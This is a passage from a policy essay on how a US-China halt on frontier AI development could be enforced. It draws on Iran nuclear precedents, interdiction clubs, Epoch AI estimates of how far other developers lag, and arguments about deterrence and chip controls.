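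The procedure worked as intended, but Russia and China refused to accept the result. They argued that the Europeans had not kept the agreement themselves and had skipped its steps for settling disputes. In October they joined Iran in telling the UN that the whole resolution had expired on schedule. The European Union restored its ban on Iranian oil, while China kept buying it.

A treaty on AI could remove the veto in the same way and run into the same problem. The rule would settle the law, at least for the side that won the vote, but it could not force the other side's customs officers and banks to apply it. Chip dealers and data-centre owners would have to choose whose reading to follow. China's Commerce Ministry has already warned companies that helping to enforce American rules against Huawei may break Chinese law, so a dealer in Singapore could face penalties whichever reading it followed.

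### Strikes by one side

On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran had broken its obligations to inspectors. Russia and China voted against the finding. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft and missiles hit the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The fighting stopped two days later. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that the strikes had delayed the programme by months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was up to two years.

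Neither estimate could account for the uranium Iran already had. According to the IAEA, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60% when the attacks began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors lost track of the stock.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, on a larger scale, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states, including the Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Fighting had paused by October, but the strait was still not fully open in November. Trump was still promising that month to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, which suggests he did not think two rounds of bombing had settled the matter. Inspectors had not verified the uranium before the second war started, so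 estimates of what either war achieved depend heavily on intelligence that outsiders can't check.

Russia and China condemned the attacks but sent no forces to defend Iran. The United States could therefore probably destroy a data centre in a country like Iran without China's consent and without a war with China. It could not assume the same about Russia, which has nuclear weapons, or about a country where Chinese troops were stationed.

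Bombing an AI project could delay training a good deal by destroying chips, which are expensive and hard for a country under sanctions to replace. It would do little about a model that already existed. Iran had to hide hundreds of kilograms of uranium, but Barnett estimates that the weights of the largest open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He points out that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy.

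Scher and colleagues' draft would forbid using an attack to overthrow a government, but the second war, in 2026, began with the killing of a government's leaders. Other governments may also have learned from that war to expect the same kind of enforcement. Leaders who expect it have a reason to bury their chips or find a protector before anyone accuses them.

### Clubs without China

Governments that can't get everyone's agreement sometimes act with those who are willing. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, and the United States had to let it go because no law forbade the sale. The following May, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative. Its members promise to use their existing laws to stop and search shipments they suspect of carrying weapons of mass destruction or the materials for them. The initiative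 has no treaty or permanent staff.

More than a hundred governments now support the Proliferation Security Initiative, including Russia, which joined in 2004. China has never joined and has questioned whether searches at sea are legal. The United States partly made up for this by signing boarding agreements with Panama and Liberia, whose flags many merchant ships fly.

In October 2003 American and European officials diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Some American officials presented this as the first success of the Proliferation Security Initiative, but others said the operation was already under way separately. Libya had also been negotiating with Britain and the United States for months, so the seizure explains at best part of its decision.

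A similar club for AI chips wouldn't need China as long as nearly all the best chips came from its members. The partners in Pax Silica make most of the equipment and memory, and they could agree to share shipping records and inspect suspicious data centres. But a club can only search what passes through its members' territory. Huawei chips could go from China to Russia by rail, and a model's weights could go anywhere over the internet. Hong Kong, a busy port for electronics, would be outside the club too. The club would get weaker as Chinese factories made more and better chips, which is also when Washington would most need China to join.

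### How long a two-power halt would last

If the two governments stopped their own developers but couldn't agree on stopping anyone else's, the halt would last until the next developer caught up. Scher and colleagues estimated, using figures from 2025, that this would take "a couple of years". Their estimate can be roughly checked against newer data.

Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that, by this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023 by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. That average is close to the six months that Scher and colleagues expect a purely American pause to gain. Trump's larger estimate is at or beyond the top of the range.

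The French company Mistral is a reasonable starting point for estimating how far the rest of the world lags behind the frontier. Its Mistral Medium 3, released on 7 May 2025, scored 135.4 in Epoch AI's table. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 136.0 on 12 September 2024, so Mistral was a little under eight months behind. The score is uncertain enough that the true lag could have been under five months or more than a year. A lag measured this way also grows by a month for every month in which a company releases nothing better, so by February 2026 the same model was seventeen months behind.

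But a developer outside the two countries doesn't have to start from its own model. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about 8 points since January 2026, by Epoch AI's measure, and the strongest of them are Chinese. People would still have their copies after a halt. The time a third party would need to reach the point where the leaders stopped is then roughly

T = 12 × G / (14 × s) months

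where G is the gap in points, 14 is the number of points the frontier has gained each year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and s is the third party's speed as a share of the frontier's. For the 8-point gap, a developer as fast as the leaders would need 12 × 8 / 14, or about seven months. Mistral's gap in May 2025 was about 12 points, because OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.3 the month before.

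| Starting point | Gap (points) | Full speed | Half speed | Quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, 2026 | 8 | 7 months | 14 months | 27 months |
| Mistral's own model, May 2025 | 12 | 10 months | 21 months | 41 months |

To take exactly two years from the open-weight model, a developer would have to move at about 29% of the frontier's speed. Nobody knows the right figure. Developers elsewhere have less computing power than the American companies that set the pace, and a halt would cut them off from new American and Chinese papers and models. On the other hand, copying is easier than discovering, and the computing needed for a single run is modest. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026 with a score of 148, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At the speed assumed in the draft treaty, 750 H100 chips could do that in 90 days:

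750 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴

The chips would have cost about $23 million in 2025. This figure leaves out experiments, failed runs and salaries, which may cost much more than the final run. Still, Israel's national supercomputer alone has more and faster chips.

A speed between a quarter and a half of the frontier's seems a fair guess, which would make the halt last between one and a little over two years. "A couple of years" is possible but towards the long end. Epoch puts the 8-point gap at only four months, presumably because the frontier has recently been rising faster than its average, so the table may even overstate how long the halt would last.

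The next developer might be an ally of one of the enforcers. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. Officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the warning was urgent partly because Chinese and Japanese models had caught up faster than intelligence agencies expected. The officials gave no measurements, and the published Japanese models described earlier were well behind. If the officials are right, though, the country most likely to end a US-Chinese halt may be Japan, which the United States has promised to defend.

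### More countries, looser alliances

Barnett's plan for restraining AI assumes that the United States and China would agree and then each bring in its allies. Barnett says this could stop working if AI development spread to more countries, because the two powers would have to satisfy more governments, or if more states were clearly aligned with neither power, because there would be nobody to bring them in.

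Both changes are already visible on a small scale. The Emirates depend on Washington for chips but joined BRICS, India has access to Mythos while Xi offers it open models, and Kazakhstan joined both the American and the Chinese AI groups. Barnett considers geopolitical change difficult to reverse and thinks a wide spread of AI hardware might be impossible to undo in practice. He also expects that governments that foresee a ban may stockpile chips. A long public negotiation about which countries to stop could therefore make the problem worse by giving every country that feared being named a reason to buy early.

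He recommends that governments discourage selling chips directly to small buyers and offer them computing power over the internet instead, so that the chips stay in a few large data centers. He also advises sending chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to comply with a future agreement. Washington neither consistently followed nor consistently rejected the first recommendation in 2026. In July it let G42 buy chips outright, and in November it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips overseas.

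A regime limited to the United States and China might still work for some time. Epoch AI describes the two countries as far ahead of everyone else, and they hold most of the world's AI computing power. Barnett agrees that the great majority of this computing power, measured by performance, is in relatively few large data centres, and that few factories make the chips. If Washington and Beijing controlled which customers those factories could supply, they could hold back most third parties without deciding which ones were dangerous.

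The strength of this case depends on what the two powers want to prevent. Going well past the frontier still takes enormous resources. Epoch's estimates of the computing power used to train GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, two of the largest American training runs, are about 65 and 85 times the figure for Kimi K2.5. Very few third countries could train a model on that scale, although the 260,000 chips Nvidia promised South Korea would be enough. Catching up takes far fewer chips, as the arithmetic for Kimi K2.5 suggests. So the leaders' control of computing power could stop most countries from overtaking them for years, but it might not stop a country from catching up and then publishing the result.

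That would be acceptable to a government whose main worry was losing its lead. It would be much less reassuring to one that thought frontier models were already dangerous, because a halt by the two leaders would only delay the same danger by a year or two.

### Threats in place of agreement

Without agreed targets, each power could still threaten any project it feared, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to do. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine this kind of deterrence as an alternative to a race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. They think deterrence could slow AI development for a while, giving researchers time to work on safety. But they doubt it could stop progress for good, because algorithms and chips would keep improving even if nobody dared to build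 a large data centre.

They also worry about escalation. If AI companies improve their security, perhaps by using AI to find and fix their own weaknesses, hacking and covert sabotage may stop working, leaving only missiles. They note that even in wartime, states with leading hacking abilities have seldom caused severe damage to a chosen target. A government might also wrongly conclude that a building held a secret training run and attack it.

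Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer agreements that each side can verify and enforce, but they would still consider deterrence if a catastrophe, or an adversary's decisive advantage, seemed close. An unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they say they can't determine whether the race or deterrence carries the greater risk.

Third parties make it harder for rivals to deter each other. Deterrence works only if everyone involved knows what will provoke an attack and believes the threat. Two powers have one such relationship to manage, but there would be 21 if each also had to deter ten other countries. In some of these, a strike would also test whether the target's patron was willing to respond. Iran's patrons did not fight for it, but Chinese planners could hardly expect the same restraint from the United States if they struck a data centre near an American air base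 in the Emirates. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing set up in September 2026 could help to prevent a mistake if they agreed to use it for other countries' data centres as well as their own.
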